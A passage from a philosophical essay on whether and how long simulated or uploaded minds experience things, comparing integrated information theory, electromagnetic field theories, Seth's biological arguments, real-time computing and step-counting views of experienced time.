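Slowing a closed simulation by a factor of *k* reduces *r* to *r*/*k* and lengthens every event from *T* to *kT*, so D stays the same. For the upload at the camera, *r* is a thousand times higher and *T* is unchanged, so D is a thousand times greater. Both results match the step view's, and both follow from the relation that Lee thinks retrospective impressions may be about.

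Lee agrees with Prosser that it is very hard to say which internal process is the timekeeper, and the oddball results suggest that a brain has several. This may not matter when comparing an emulation with the brain it copies, because every candidate process speeds up by the same factor and so gives a ratio of a thousand. But the ratio between a human and a hummingbird, or between two digital minds with different designs, could depend on which process we choose. Even where the ratio is clear, D measures a pain against the sufferer's internal clock. A mind with no such clock could still be in pain, but D could not measure how long the pain lasted.

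## Theories that tie consciousness to the physical process

The discussion so far has mostly assumed that a running program could have experiences and covered only how long they would last. On the physical-process view, that assumption may be false, because consciousness may need something that a sequence of computational states leaves out. Supporters of this view disagree about whether that is a causal structure, an electromagnetic field, or the self-maintaining activity of living cells.

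Two systems help show what each proposal implies about speed. One is the faster of the two brains described earlier, a physical duplicate of an ordinary brain in which everything happens twice as fast. The other is a conventional computer running an emulation of the same brain. If a theory rules out experience in the computer because it is the wrong kind of physical system, changing its speed will not give it experience. If the theory requires events to happen at a particular rate in seconds, the fast duplicate should fail that requirement too.

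### How integrated information theory measures a system

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, identifies an experience with the causal structure of the physical system that has it. Measuring that structure starts with a table that gives, for each state the system could be in, the probability of each possible next state. In principle, an experimenter could fill in the table by putting the system into every state in turn and watching what happened.

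The next step is to imagine cutting the system into parts and to ask how much less its current state would then determine about its past and future states. Ignoring several refinements, the loss for a particular next state is

p log₂(p/q)

where p is the probability of that state in the intact system and q is its probability after the cut. Suppose two switches each copy the other's last position. If the first is on, the second will certainly be on next, so p is 1. With the connection cut, the second switch's next position is a coin toss, so q is ½ and the loss is one bit. Two unconnected switches would lose nothing. The system's integrated information, φₛ, is the loss from the cut that makes the least difference. According to IIT, only a system that maximises φₛ, called a complex, is conscious.

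This measure depends on how the parts affect one another, not just on what the system does. Campero and colleagues reproduce an example with three circuits of three on-off units each. All three circuits count inputs, produce an output after every eighth, and move through a cycle of eight overall states by the same rule, but they are wired differently. In one circuit the three units form a single complex, while in another φₛ for the whole is zero and the circuit splits into two smaller complexes. Under IIT, then, the sequence of overall states isn't enough to determine a system's consciousness, whatever speed it runs at. This is consistent with Chalmers's principle, since his "fine-grained" organisation includes the rules for each component.

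### The time grain

The probabilities also depend on how long the experimenter waits before looking for the next state. A neuron's state hardly changes in a microsecond, but its present state may be almost no help in predicting its state an hour later. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) allows, in principle, for updates of minutes, milliseconds or microseconds, and for units as large as brain regions or as small as atoms. Under IIT's exclusion postulate, however, a conscious system has one definite set of units and one definite time grain, which is the grain that gives the system the most integrated information.

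The relevant scale need not be the finest. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (2016) compares the causal power of small elements with that of larger units built from them, rather than assuming that the smallest parts have all of it. The result can depend on details of the measure, which its developers are still revising. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) uses an updated version to re-examine a pair of unreliable logic gates, and finds that whether the pair scores higher as one unit than as two separate gates depends on how deterministic the gates are.

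For the fast duplicate, the result is simple. Let P(τ) be the table of probabilities for an interval τ in the original brain. Twice as much happens in the duplicate in the same time, so its table for that interval is P(2τ). Its integrated information therefore satisfies

φ_fast(τ) = φ_original(2τ)

If the original's value peaks at 30 milliseconds, the duplicate's reaches the same peak at 15 milliseconds. IIT specifies a duration in seconds for each brain, but that duration shrinks in proportion when the brain speeds up. Under the theory, the duplicate therefore has the same causal structure as the original at each corresponding moment, and so the same experience.

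### Time as a structure

IIT also has an account of why experience seems to stretch over time. In *Why does time feel the way it does?*, Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024) propose that the feeling of time flowing corresponds to the causal structure of a "directed grid", a row of units whose connections are stronger in one direction. Their model has seven units. Sounds reach the row through a delay line, so one end registers what is happening now and the other what happened a little earlier. Each unit covers about 30 milliseconds, so the row retains a trace of about 210 milliseconds of clock time.

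The experience of those 210 milliseconds depends on a single state of the row, which itself lasts about 30 milliseconds. Comolatti and his co-authors sum this up by calling time "a structure, not a process". Groups of neighbouring units correspond to short and long moments within the experienced present. These moments overlap and contain one another in an order that runs from "now" to "then". On this account, a moment's duration is a feature of the structure and corresponds to the number of instants, or shortest moments, it contains, rather than to a number of milliseconds.

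In the fast duplicate, each instant would cover 15 milliseconds and the whole present 105. The present would still contain seven instants arranged in the same way, so a note that filled two of them would seem as long as before. This agrees with the step view about what the experience is like, but only for durations within one short present. Adding up presents to measure a whole headache is harder. Comolatti and colleagues suggest that the brain specifies a new structure at every tick of clock time. If a tick is a picosecond, as they suppose for illustration, the brain specifies 30 billion structures in 30 milliseconds, nearly all of them identical. Counting them would hardly be a natural way to measure how much someone had experienced.

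Nobody knows whether the brain contains the grids that the account requires, although Comolatti and colleagues suggest looking in the auditory cortex. They predict that stimulating the "then" end of a grid would make a person hear a sound as having occurred slightly earlier. They also predict that the whole experienced present depends on one brief brain state, not on activity that lasts as long as the experienced present. Confirming this second prediction would count against the extensional model. But a match between the structure of a grid and the structure of experienced time would not explain why the grid's structure feels like time passing rather than like a row of arrows in space. Proponents of IIT answer that the experience and the causal structure are identical, which is the claim a critic will dispute.

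### Why IIT excludes the conventional computer

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) analysed pairs of small systems in which one, a basic stored-program computer, simulated the other. The two were functionally equivalent, but according to IIT they did not have the same experience, whatever function the simulated system performed. They conclude that a computer could imitate a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating the neurons in their brain, without replicating their experience.

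The reason is that each gate in a processor connects directly to only a few others. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Christof Koch suspect that a computer simulating a brain would break up into many tiny complexes with little integrated information, existing at the timescale of the computer's clock. They compare the simulated brain to a simulated star, which doesn't bend the space around the computer.

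Chalmers asked why the computer shouldn't count as conscious at a coarser grain, since the program's states are also states of the machine. Campero and colleagues report the reply that integrated information is low at every level, because the program's states affect one another only through components such as a serial processor. Slowing the computer until the emulation ran at the speed of a real brain wouldn't raise integrated information, because the tiny complexes would update more slowly but be no larger.

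A functionalist can reply with the replacement argument, which *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses against IIT. If separate chips replace the neurons and keep the same connections, then according to IIT, the experience might survive. But suppose a single processor then gradually takes over the chips' jobs. The person says the same things throughout, but according to IIT, the experience disappears. A defender of IIT has to accept that someone can sincerely report an experience they aren't having.

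Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, offer a different reply. They agree that an observer's labels can't make a machine conscious, and they require the computational states to be real distinctions in the machine that make a difference when somebody intervenes on it. In their earlier work, two states counted as the same if they would lead to the same outputs for every possible sequence of future inputs:

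o(δ*(x, w)) = o(δ*(y, w)) for every w

Here x and y are the states, w is a sequence of inputs, δ* gives the state that the sequence leads to, and o gives the output. This test cannot distinguish a brain from a giant lookup table with the same responses, so an expanded version also includes interventions on a system's internal parts and measurements of those parts. If consciousness depends on this richer structure, a simulation that actually has the structure is conscious.

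Kanai and Ma say that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation must name the structure it lacks, though they don't claim that every simulation is conscious. IIT names the causal structure of the hardware. The remaining dispute is whether that structure matters once the program's own states depend on one another in the right way. In Kanai and Ma's formula, the sequence w contains inputs in order but no durations, so fast and slow runs count as the same unless a theorist adds measurements by an outside clock.

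### Electromagnetic fields

Neurons send signals to one another and also produce an electromagnetic field. McFadden (2020), in *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, identifies consciousness with information in this field. He argues that neurons and ordinary computers integrate information only over time, because an output depends on many earlier inputs, whereas a field combines contributions from many sources at each point in space. *Carving Nature at Its Joints* gives the example of a computer that forecasts rain. The last logic gate's output depends on all the data, but the gates before it worked at different times, so no physical thing contains all the combined information at once.

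A field doesn't automatically keep its proportions when the process producing it speeds up. For charges that move much more slowly than light, the main part of the electric field is

E(x) = (1/4πε₀) Σ qᵢ (x − xᵢ)/|x − xᵢ|³

where xᵢ is the position of charge qᵢ, and ε₀ is a constant. Only the positions matter here. If the charges in the duplicate go through the same positions in half the time, this part of the field goes through the same shapes in half the time too. Magnetic fields depend on currents, though, and a current doubles when the same charge flows in half the time. A changing magnetic field in turn adds a further contribution to the electric field, which grows with the square of the speed.

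| | Twice the speed | A thousand times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Electric field due to the positions of charges | 1 | 1 |
| Magnetic field | 2 | 1,000 |
| Electric field due to the changing magnetic field | 4 | 1 million |
| Power radiated by an oscillating charge | 16 | 1 trillion |

The numbers are multiples of the values in the ordinary brain, and they differ because the speed of light stays the same. Dyson's scaled copy would avoid the mismatch only if the field were scaled along with the matter, which would require doubling the speed of light in a copy of the same size.

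The mismatch is tiny at double speed because the effects that scale differently are extremely weak at normal speed. Light crosses a human head in about half a nanosecond, while one cycle of a 40-hertz brain rhythm lasts 25 milliseconds, or 50 million times as long. At a million times normal speed, the crossing would take about 2 per cent of a cycle, and the field's pattern would begin to change noticeably.

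Whether the fast duplicate's experiences would differ from the original's depends on which features of the field carry experience. McFadden argues that the field combines information across space, which doesn't require any particular frequency. If only the pattern of the electric field matters, the duplicate should have almost exactly the original's experiences, but they might differ if the strength of the magnetic field matters too. Speeding up only part of the system would cause more trouble, because McFadden holds that the conscious field influences neurons. A neuron's membrane takes milliseconds to respond to an outside voltage, so a field that fluctuated a thousand times faster would barely influence ordinary neurons.

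A conventional computer fails McFadden's test at any speed, because the field around its chips reflects the layout of the hardware rather than the simulated brain. In *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits* (2025), he still concludes that current AI systems are not conscious, and proposes machines that compute with fields as a route to conscious AI.

Some of the evidence for field theories fits functionalism equally well. Campero and colleagues mention a study in which neurons responding to a visual stimulus fired in sync when an animal attended to the stimulus and out of sync when it didn't. Synchronous firing produces a stronger field, but it also makes signals reach other neurons at the same moment, so the finding doesn't show which effect matters. A functionalist can add the field's influence on neurons to the emulation and ask what else a conscious mind would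 need. McFadden would answer that the simulated field still isn't a single physical thing that combines the information, but it isn't obvious why experience should require one. Changes in a real field also take time to travel, so even a real field combines what its sources were doing at slightly different times.

### Seth's argument from timing

In his 2026 essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth uses time as part of his case against conscious programs. Turing's definition of an algorithm leaves open how long each step takes, but a living system can't wait indefinitely between steps. It must keep repairing itself because the second law of thermodynamics drives it towards disorder, and a cell that paused its repairs for a million years would not survive. Seth concludes that brain activity belongs to continuous physical time in a way that algorithms don't.

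In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Seth lists fine-grained timing among the things a brain may do that are not computations in Turing's sense. He also gives reasons to think that a neuron's signalling is inseparable from its upkeep. Some neurons appear to fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals, and nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal, spreads freely through cell membranes. A silicon replacement would have to reproduce all this, so Seth doubts the first step of the replacement argument, that a neuron could be replaced with a silicon equivalent.

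The contrast between algorithms and organisms is real, but it doesn't show that the absolute rate matters. A cell stays alive if it repairs damage at least as fast as damage occurs. Both happen twice as fast in the fast duplicate, so the balance is the same and the duplicate is as alive as the original. Seth's argument gives no reason to think its experiences differ. A cell would die if its repairs slowed while damage continued at the usual rate. Living things therefore depend on the relative rates of many processes, some of which their surroundings control.

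The emulation contains simulated decay and simulated repair in the same proportion. Seth objects that nothing in the computer is actually decaying as the simulation depicts, just as nothing gets wet in a computer that forecasts rain. The computer itself counters disorder by keeping its 1s and 0s intact, which has no connection with the simulated cells. The objection applies to simulated life at any speed. It depends on the further claim that consciousness requires life. Seth says he has no knock-down argument for this claim and acknowledges that it is a minority view.

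Seth also says that experience flows and does not stutter from state to state. This adds little, because several accounts of temporal experience, including IIT's, explain the impression of flow in terms of a single brief state.

A functionalist could accept that timing matters to what the brain does and include it in the description of the computation, as real-time computing does. Seth warns that a digital approximation of a continuous, chaotic process will generally not be exact. A functionalist could reply that an emulation may not need to be exact. If random noise sent a person's brain down a slightly different path, the person would still be conscious, so an emulation that departs from one particular path might still behave as some possible brain would. The two sides still disagree about Seth's distinction between simulating a process and carrying it out.

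### Computation that depends on its medium

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru argue that the brain computes, but not in the way a digital computer does. In their December 2025 paper, they propose searching for the right kind of "computing matter" instead of the right program (reported in SciTechDaily, *The Brain's Strange Way of Computing Could Explain Consciousness*). They present this "biological computationalism" as a third path between computational functionalism and the view that consciousness requires biology (Research in Estonia, *Biological computation*, 2026).

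Milinkovic and Aru describe biological computation as a hybrid of discrete events and continuous processes, shaped by the body's energy supply and without a clean division into levels. Chandaria and colleagues explain that activity in ion channels, in the branches of neurons and across the whole brain is so closely coupled that a change at one scale alters the entire computation. Engineers design computers to avoid this, so that a programmer can ignore what the transistors are doing. Milinkovic and Aru allow that a machine made of materials other than carbon could qualify if it computed in the same way as the brain.

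Seth describes artificial circuits that depended on their physical medium. Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to configure reprogrammable chips, and some of the resulting circuits worked only because of where their components were relative to the power supply. Others depended on the room's temperature, so to solve this Thompson tried evolving circuits in fridges set to different temperatures. Copying only the intended logic of such a circuit to another chip could leave out what made it work.

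The fast duplicate keeps every coupling between scales in proportion, so it computes in the same biological way as the original, which the conventional computer doesn't do at any speed. But the theory makes execution speed a less useful idea. An operator can speed up a program by changing one clock, because the higher levels speed up with it. In a brain, making the ion channels faster without also changing the energy supply and the spread of chemicals would change the computation as well as its pace.

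A functionalist can reply that close coupling shows only how detailed an emulation has to be. If no higher level works independently of the lower ones, the emulation can simulate the molecules, and a change at one simulated scale will then affect all the others. Milinkovic and Aru can object that the computer's own physical levels remain separate and that the simulated coupling exists only at the top level. The functionalist will then ask why it should matter to the mind that the transistors running it form a separate level. Kanai and Ma's argument raises much the same question for IIT.

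### When the absolute rate would matter

IIT, Seth's argument and biological computationalism rule out consciousness in the conventional computer, or make it doubtful, at every speed. They also give no reason to deny that the fast duplicate has the original's experiences. McFadden's theory has the same implications, except for any effect of the small changes in the field. For the absolute rate to matter, a theory has to connect experience to a quantity that doesn't scale with everything else.

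Seth cites Francis Crick and Christof Koch's 1990 proposal, which links consciousness to synchronised activity in the gamma band, around 40 cycles per second. The duplicate has the synchrony too, so the proposal would exclude it only if the frequency had to be roughly 40 cycles per second by an outside clock.

Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff's quantum theory contains a more principled absolute rate. They connect consciousness with the collapse of quantum states inside neurons, and Penrose's estimate of how long a collapse takes is

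τ ≈ ħ/E_G

where ħ is again the reduced Planck constant and E_G is a gravitational energy that depends on how far apart the two possible arrangements of mass are. If the duplicate has the same masses in the same places, and gravity is no stronger, τ stays the same while its neurons fire twice as fast. It would then have half as many collapses for each thought. On this theory, its experience could differ from the original's even though it behaved identically.

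Functionalists reply to any such theory with the dial argument from earlier. Even if a law of physics explained the cut-off, the duplicate would still be badly mistaken about its own experience.

Theories that require only the right organisation avoid this problem, but they don't settle the disagreement between the step view and the clock-time view. IIT, for example, assigns a quantity of experience to each moment, but it doesn't specify whether to add these quantities up over seconds or over matching stages of the two brains' activity.

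## Whether a mind must keep pace with the world around it

Perceiving and acting have deadlines, as cell repair does in Seth's argument from timing. Someone crossing a road has to notice an approaching car before it arrives. If being ready to get out of the car's way is part of perceiving it, a program that goes through the right states too slowly might lack something a mind needs. This objection allows for minds made of silicon if they are fast enough.

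### Turning down the speed

In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols to produce sensible answers to questions. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. In a commentary on Searle's *Minds, Brains and Programs*, published in *The Mind's I*, Hofstadter (1981) treats the room as one setting of a machine for generating thought experiments. Its five knobs control the material of the simulation, how closely the simulation copies the brain, its physical size, the kind of "demon" that carries out the steps, and how fast the demon works.

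In Searle's Chinese room, the man performs perhaps one operation every few seconds. At that speed, the Chinese speaker he is simulating, whom Hofstadter imagines as a woman, would answer about once a century, with luck. Hofstadter thinks this is one reason readers identify with the man and not with her.

The philosopher John Haugeland imagined a different case, in which a woman's neurons have stopped passing chemical signals to one another and a tiny demon does it for them, moving between synapses in trillionths of a second. Searle accepted that this woman understands what she says. Hofstadter then enlarges her brain to the size of the Earth and slows the demon to a human pace. He thinks anyone who listened to her before should still listen to her.

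Searle accepted the fast case because her neurons still had the right causal powers, so he could perhaps accept the slow one too. The comparison suggests that we may doubt that slow systems have minds partly because we can't imagine talking to one, though it doesn't prove that they have minds.

### Dennett on fast thinking

Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, agrees with Hofstadter that the right program could give a machine a mind, but insists that the program has to run fast enough. A creature that can't work out what matters in its changing surroundings in time to fend for itself is not "practically intelligent", however complex it is. He compares a slow mind to missile-defence software that makes all the right decisions but runs a thousand times too slowly to intercept anything.

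Suppose two machines run the same program, but one, made of beer cans and string, is about a million times slower. They have the same abilities in the sense that they compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through the real world. Dennett thinks we may for that reason call the fast one "literally a mind", but not the slow one.

On this view, intelligence requires no particular speed. Dennett says that in a universe where everything that mattered happened a hundred times more slowly, an intelligence could slow down by the same factor "without any loss". It would be hopeless only if it returned to our universe.

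Dennett also thought that digital computers might never be fast enough. He cited Terrence Sejnowski's estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, about 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the day. The largest supercomputers now exceed that figure, but Dennett worried that it might be far too low. If neurons used their own molecules to compute, a chip might be unable to simulate them in time. The forum post *Is the mind a program?* raises a similar doubt about what it calls practical computational functionalism, which requires a simulation to complete at least one simulated second per second of real time. These arguments concern whether anyone could build an artificial mind able to live among people, and they give no reason to think that a slower one would experience nothing.

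Dennett's essay is about intelligence and control, and sets consciousness aside. Its argument would apply to experience only if a system had to be able to cope with its surroundings to have any experience. That is hard to believe about people. Dennett mentions a suggestion that some patients with Parkinson's disease who seem demented have brains that are very slow but otherwise normal. If so, they may be unable to keep up with a conversation, but nobody would infer that they feel nothing. Dreamers also have experiences without coping with their surroundings.

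### The dynamical critique of computation

Tim van Gelder and Robert Port object more generally that a theory of cognition has to explain how mental processes unfold in real time, and that a program doesn't explain this. Van Gelder proposes that people are dynamical systems instead of digital computers. A dynamical system is a set of quantities that change together according to a rule, usually a differential equation. The equation gives the rate at which each quantity changes, so it determines how long the process takes.

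Scott Kelso's work on finger movements shows why rates might matter. People who move both index fingers in time with a metronome can keep them either in step or exactly out of step, as long as the beat is slow. Above a certain rate, one pattern suddenly takes over. Kelso's model explains the switch by the frequency of the movement, without assuming that the brain represents that frequency or issues an instruction to switch. The encyclopedia entry *Dynamical Systems Hypothesis in Cognitive Science* gives dancing as another example, in which hearing, movement and music influence one another as the dance proceeds.

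Weiskopf (2004), in *The Place of Time in Cognition*, distinguishes two claims in the argument. One is that the mind passes through a continuum of states, which no series of discrete steps could capture. Weiskopf replies that a continuous physical change need not be a mental one. A chemical can drift slightly further across a synapse without changing what a person is thinking, and tennis players may not need to register every small difference in the ball's flight.

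The other claim is that the speed of mental processes affects how well a creature gets by. Weiskopf accepts this but thinks a computational theory can include a duration for each basic operation. If comparing two items takes 40 milliseconds, for example, a search that needs ten comparisons should take 400. Critics call such figures arbitrary because a theorist can choose whichever ones fit the data. Weiskopf answers that an estimate from one task can be tested on another that uses the same operation, and that studies of neurons can constrain it further. He adds that a well-known dynamical model of decision-making has the same weakness, since its developers set the parameter *h*, the time taken to consider one pair of consequences, by fitting the data.

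Other defenders of computation give timing a larger role. Andy Clark suggests that the timing of brain activity could help determine which representation a brain state is, so a rhythm might carry information. Ritchie and Klein, in *Computing in the nick of time*, say that Clark and Gualtiero Piccinini both think timing matters to physical computation because it limits which physical processes can carry out a given abstract computation. Piccinini (2010), in *The Resilience of Computationalism*, argues more generally that objections based on features of the brain tend to rely on a false contrast between those features and computation, or on too vague an idea of computation.

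These replies show that a computational theory can predict how long thinking takes, but not that the duration is irrelevant to experience. Zenon Pylyshyn's version of the reply, which Weiskopf discusses, may suggest that it is irrelevant. Pylyshyn holds that dividing 256 by 16 has no duration as a type of mental event, even if everyone happens to take the same time over it. Only particular episodes of division have durations. A defender of the clock-time view can agree, because someone's headache on Tuesday afternoon is also a particular episode and so has a duration.

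### When timing is part of the task

Ritchie and Klein think all these defenders concede too much by treating timing as something outside the computation. In real-time computing, a result counts as correct only if it arrives at the right time. Engineers distinguish hard, firm and soft deadlines. Missing a hard deadline even once is a total failure. A system can survive missing a firm deadline occasionally, but the late result is worthless. A result that misses a soft deadline loses only some of its value.

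Consider a robot that balances a metre-long pole with a weight at the top. The pole starts to lean by one degree. If the base stays still, the lean grows approximately as

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t/τ), where τ = √(L/g)

Here θ₀ is the initial lean, L is the length of the pole and g is the acceleration due to gravity, so τ is about 0.32 seconds. The lean reaches five degrees after about 0.73 seconds. Suppose the motor can't recover the pole beyond that point. A controller that calculates the right movement in a tenth of a second will recover the pole. At a tenth of the speed, the same program takes a full second to reach the same answer, which is right for a lean of one degree, but by then the pole has leaned too far to recover.

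A result can come too early as well as too late, so speed alone isn't enough. Ritchie and Klein's main example is the version of *Pac-Man* for the Atari 2600 console. An old television draws one line every 63.6 microseconds. To show different dots on the left and right of the maze, the program had to change the graphics data while the beam was partway across the screen. The dots came out as rectangles because the machine couldn't draw round ones in the time available, so their shape can't be explained from the game's rules alone.

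Ritchie and Klein object to making the task timeless again by including the time in the answer ("produce A at time T"). They argue that this specifies what the machine ought to do, whereas we want to know how it reliably does it. They also explain why their argument for counting timing as part of a computation doesn't extend to a computer's price or appearance. An ugly, expensive adding machine can still add correctly, but an autopilot fails at its job if it finishes its landing calculations too late to land the plane.

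If the brain is a real-time system, a full description of what it computes must include its deadlines. Campero and colleagues classify objections to conscious computers by whether they concern the function a system computes, how it computes that function or what it is physically made of, and by how much they would rule out. They class the objection from physical time as one about how a system computes, and give it the lowest of three degrees of force because it leaves open whether digital systems can be conscious. This seems right, since the controllers that meet such deadlines are digital computers.

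They consider an argument by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith much more far-reaching. The argument is that consciousness depends on chaotic interaction between brain, body and environment, which a digital computer can only approximate. If that is true, running the computer faster won't help.

### Slowing the mind and its world together

Dennett remarked that slowing down the outside world would have the same effect as speeding up the machine, "if that made sense". It does make sense in a closed simulation, such as one that contains both the robot and its pole.

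| | Clock time to calculate the movement | Clock time until the pole is past saving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller and pole at normal speed | 0.1 seconds | 0.73 seconds | The pole stays up |
| Only the controller ten times slower | 1 second | 0.73 seconds | The pole falls |
| Both ten times slower | 1 second | 7.3 seconds | The pole stays up |

The same is true of any mind and world that a dynamical theorist could describe with differential equations. Let m be the state of the mind and w the state of its world, with each affecting the other:

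dm/dt = f(m, w) and dw/dt = g(m, w)

Slowing everything by a factor of k divides both rates by k. If m(t) and w(t) solve the original equations, m(t/k) and w(t/k) solve the slowed ones, so the mind and its world go through the same states together but take k times as long. If only the mind's rate, f, is divided by k, the world changes more before the mind has responded, and the two generally go through a different sequence of states.

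The equations contain time, so van Gelder and Port are right that the equations specify more than the order of states. But this doesn't create a new problem for the slowed mind. If simulated people repeat Kelso's experiment, their fingers switch to the favoured pattern at the usual number of beats per simulated second, which might be one beat every few minutes on a clock outside the simulation. The switching rate depends on the rest of the body, which has slowed too.

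According to Ritchie and Klein, a computer's deadlines come from the other systems it has to work with. The simulated mind has to work with simulated eyes, muscles and cars, and it meets all their deadlines in model time. The operator might want the run to finish by Friday, but missing that deadline would not affect the simulated mind.

The objection still applies inside the simulation if the mind is slowed more than its world. A mind running at a tenth of its world's speed would walk into simulated traffic, as a slow robot would walk into real traffic. Someone could also deny that dodging a simulated car counts as coping with anything, but that is an objection to living in a simulation at any speed.

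### Ordinary cameras and limbs

Suppose an emulation connected to a microphone runs a thousand times slower than a brain, and somebody asks it a question that takes two seconds to say. The question lasts two milliseconds of model time. A voice that vibrates 200 times a second reaches the emulation at 200,000 vibrations per second of model time, about ten times the highest frequency that people can hear. The emulation would hear at most a faint click, and probably nothing.

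An engineer could solve the problem by recording the question and playing it back over 33 minutes. The emulation would hear an ordinary voice and answer, and the engineer could record the reply and speed it up. The conversation would be more like an exchange of letters, but the emulation would understand it. The recorder would change only the speed of the speech, so the understanding would be the emulation's own. Without the recorder, the emulation couldn't keep up with the people around it, but it could still think and remember, and presumably still have experiences if it had them before.

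Running too fast also causes trouble. Suppose a person's hand starts to move a tenth of a second after the brain sends a command, and the upload watching the falling mug controls a robot arm with the same delay. At a thousand times the speed of a brain, the upload waits 100 seconds of model time before the arm starts to move. Habits inherited from the original brain would lead it to conclude that the command had failed and to send a stronger one, so the arm would overshoot. The upload has plenty of time to decide to catch the mug, but it would have to learn to plan the whole movement in advance, as engineers do when they steer a rover on Mars.

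## Which steps would measure experienced time

The upload's 100-second wait for its robot arm is measured in model time. During the wait, the computer also goes through many processor cycles and arithmetic operations, and a step theorist could in principle count any of them. In the forum thread on clock speed, Tomasik remarks that if an algorithm for happiness takes 20 steps, running them matters equally at any speed. But another programmer might write the same algorithm in 15 steps, and a processor might carry out each step as several smaller ones. So even if speed makes no difference, we still don't know how much experience 20 steps contain.

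If two runs use the same program on the same hardware and differ only in speed, every way of counting steps gives the same total for both. The choice of unit matters only when the hardware or the program changes.

### Counting one second of a brain emulation

Suppose an emulator advances a brain by 0.1 milliseconds at each update, and each update takes 10¹³ operations. One second of model time then takes 10,000 updates and

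10,000 × 10¹³ = 10¹⁷ operations.

A computer with 10⁸ processing units, each performing one operation per cycle at a billion cycles a second, completes 10¹⁷ operations per second, so the emulation runs in real time. On a computer with 10⁹ units it runs ten times faster, if the work divides evenly among them. The table also includes a run on the smaller computer with the update interval halved to 0.05 milliseconds.

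| For one second of model time | 10⁸ units | 10⁹ units | 10⁸ units, half the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Operations | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Processor cycles | 10⁹ | 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁹ |
| Clock time | 1 second | 0.1 seconds | 2 seconds |

Processor cycles are the easiest candidate to reject. The larger computer has ten times as many units working during each cycle, so it needs a tenth as many cycles to take the emulated brain through exactly the same states. If cycles measured experienced time, an operator could make a headache feel a tenth as long by adding processors. Adding up the cycles of every unit would give 10¹⁷ on both computers, but that is another way of counting operations.

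The forum post *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* converts cycles into thinking speed. It assumes that brain-like hardware could compute a thought in about a thousand cycles, and arrives at a speed-up of about a million. The calculation depends on already knowing what counts as a thought. The smaller computer in the table uses a billion cycles to produce one second of thinking, so the conversion rate depends on the hardware.

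The number of operations is the same on both computers, but it doubles when the programmer halves the interval. It also depends on details unrelated to the brain. A programmer might have the computer perform every calculation twice to catch errors, and it would be odd if this made a toothache last twice as long. Counting operations also confuses the length of an experience with the size of the mind. A brain with twice as many neurons would need roughly twice as many operations per model second, but a tune wouldn't last twice as long for it. Another contributor to the thread thought that such a brain would generate twice as much pleasure. Tomasik replied that extra parallel computation counts only if it enhances the conscious feeling. Their disagreement is about how much goes on at once rather than how long it lasts.

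Updates are a more tempting unit, since each one takes the whole brain from one state to the next. But the number of updates can double with almost no effect on what the brain does. Suppose the voltage V across a cell membrane decays towards zero according to

dV/dt = −V/τ

where τ is 10 milliseconds. A simple emulator multiplies V by (1 − h/τ) at each update, where h is the update interval. After 10 milliseconds, the fraction of the voltage that remains is

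(1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366 for h = 0.1 milliseconds

(1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.367 for h = 0.05 milliseconds

and the exact answer is 0.368. In a whole brain, such small errors could build up until particular neurons fired at different moments, but the brain would still work at the same pace and do the same kinds of things. As the interval shrinks towards zero, the number of updates grows without limit while the voltage settles at 0.368. A count of updates therefore measures how finely the programmer has divided the process. The original brain has no updates at all, so the count couldn't compare the emulation even with the person it copies.

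Only model time stays at one second on all three runs. On its own it is just a label, as with the programmer who calls each generation of Life a year. In a brain emulation the label means something because one simulated second contains what the original brain does in a second, such as about ten cycles of its alpha rhythm. Those ten cycles would still be there if the programmer renamed the second an hour. The progress of the brain's own processes is what carries over from one run to another, and model time is a convenient way to track it. If the brain's experience comes in discrete frames, their number would also be the same on all three runs, because they belong to the brain and not to the computer.

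A step theorist should therefore count steps at whatever level of organisation experience depends on. For a brain emulation, this rules out cycles, operations and updates as units. The theorist doesn't need to know exactly which neural processes matter, because they all advance at the same rate as model time.

### Variable intervals and stored results

Many simulators take long steps while little is changing and short ones when neurons fire. Suppose that a brain is busy for 0.2 seconds of a model second, with updates every 0.1 milliseconds, and quiet for the other 0.8, with updates every millisecond. The busy part takes 2,000 updates and the quiet part 800. These counts depend on how much numerical error the programmer will tolerate, and a stricter limit would add updates without making the brain any busier. So even if more experience occurs when more is happening, the number of updates doesn't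 reliably measure it. Some simulators have no overall update and recalculate each neuron only when a signal reaches it. Model time is still defined in these cases, because every simulated event is assigned a time.

It runs into trouble when a computer skips part of the history. HashLife, an algorithm for the Game of Life that Bill Gosper published in 1984, does this. In Life, a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its immediate neighbours, so influence spreads by at most one cell per generation. The contents of a block 1,024 cells across therefore determine what its central 512 by 512 square will contain 256 generations later. HashLife works this out once and stores the answer. When an identical block appears again, the computer looks up the result for generation 256 without computing the generations in between. A program that updated every cell in the block at every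 generation would perform about 268 million cell updates to get there.

The Game of Life can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, so a step theorist should allow that a Life pattern could have a mind. Suppose that one minute of such a mind's history occurs twice, with identical surroundings, and that the computer calculates the first occurrence and retrieves the stored result for the second. Two minutes pass in model time. But the argument that speed makes no difference depends on the states actually occurring, and most of them don't occur during the retrieval. If experience requires those states, the repeated minute contains little or no experience, although the mind will remember it as usual. If experience doesn't require them, a mind can live through a minute while a computer reads one entry in a table, and it becomes hard to say why the computer has to run the simulation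 at all.

Kanai and Ma's expanded test supports the view that the repeated minute is missing from experienced time. The test depends on what would happen if someone intervened on the system's internal parts, and a retrieval has no intermediate states to intervene on.

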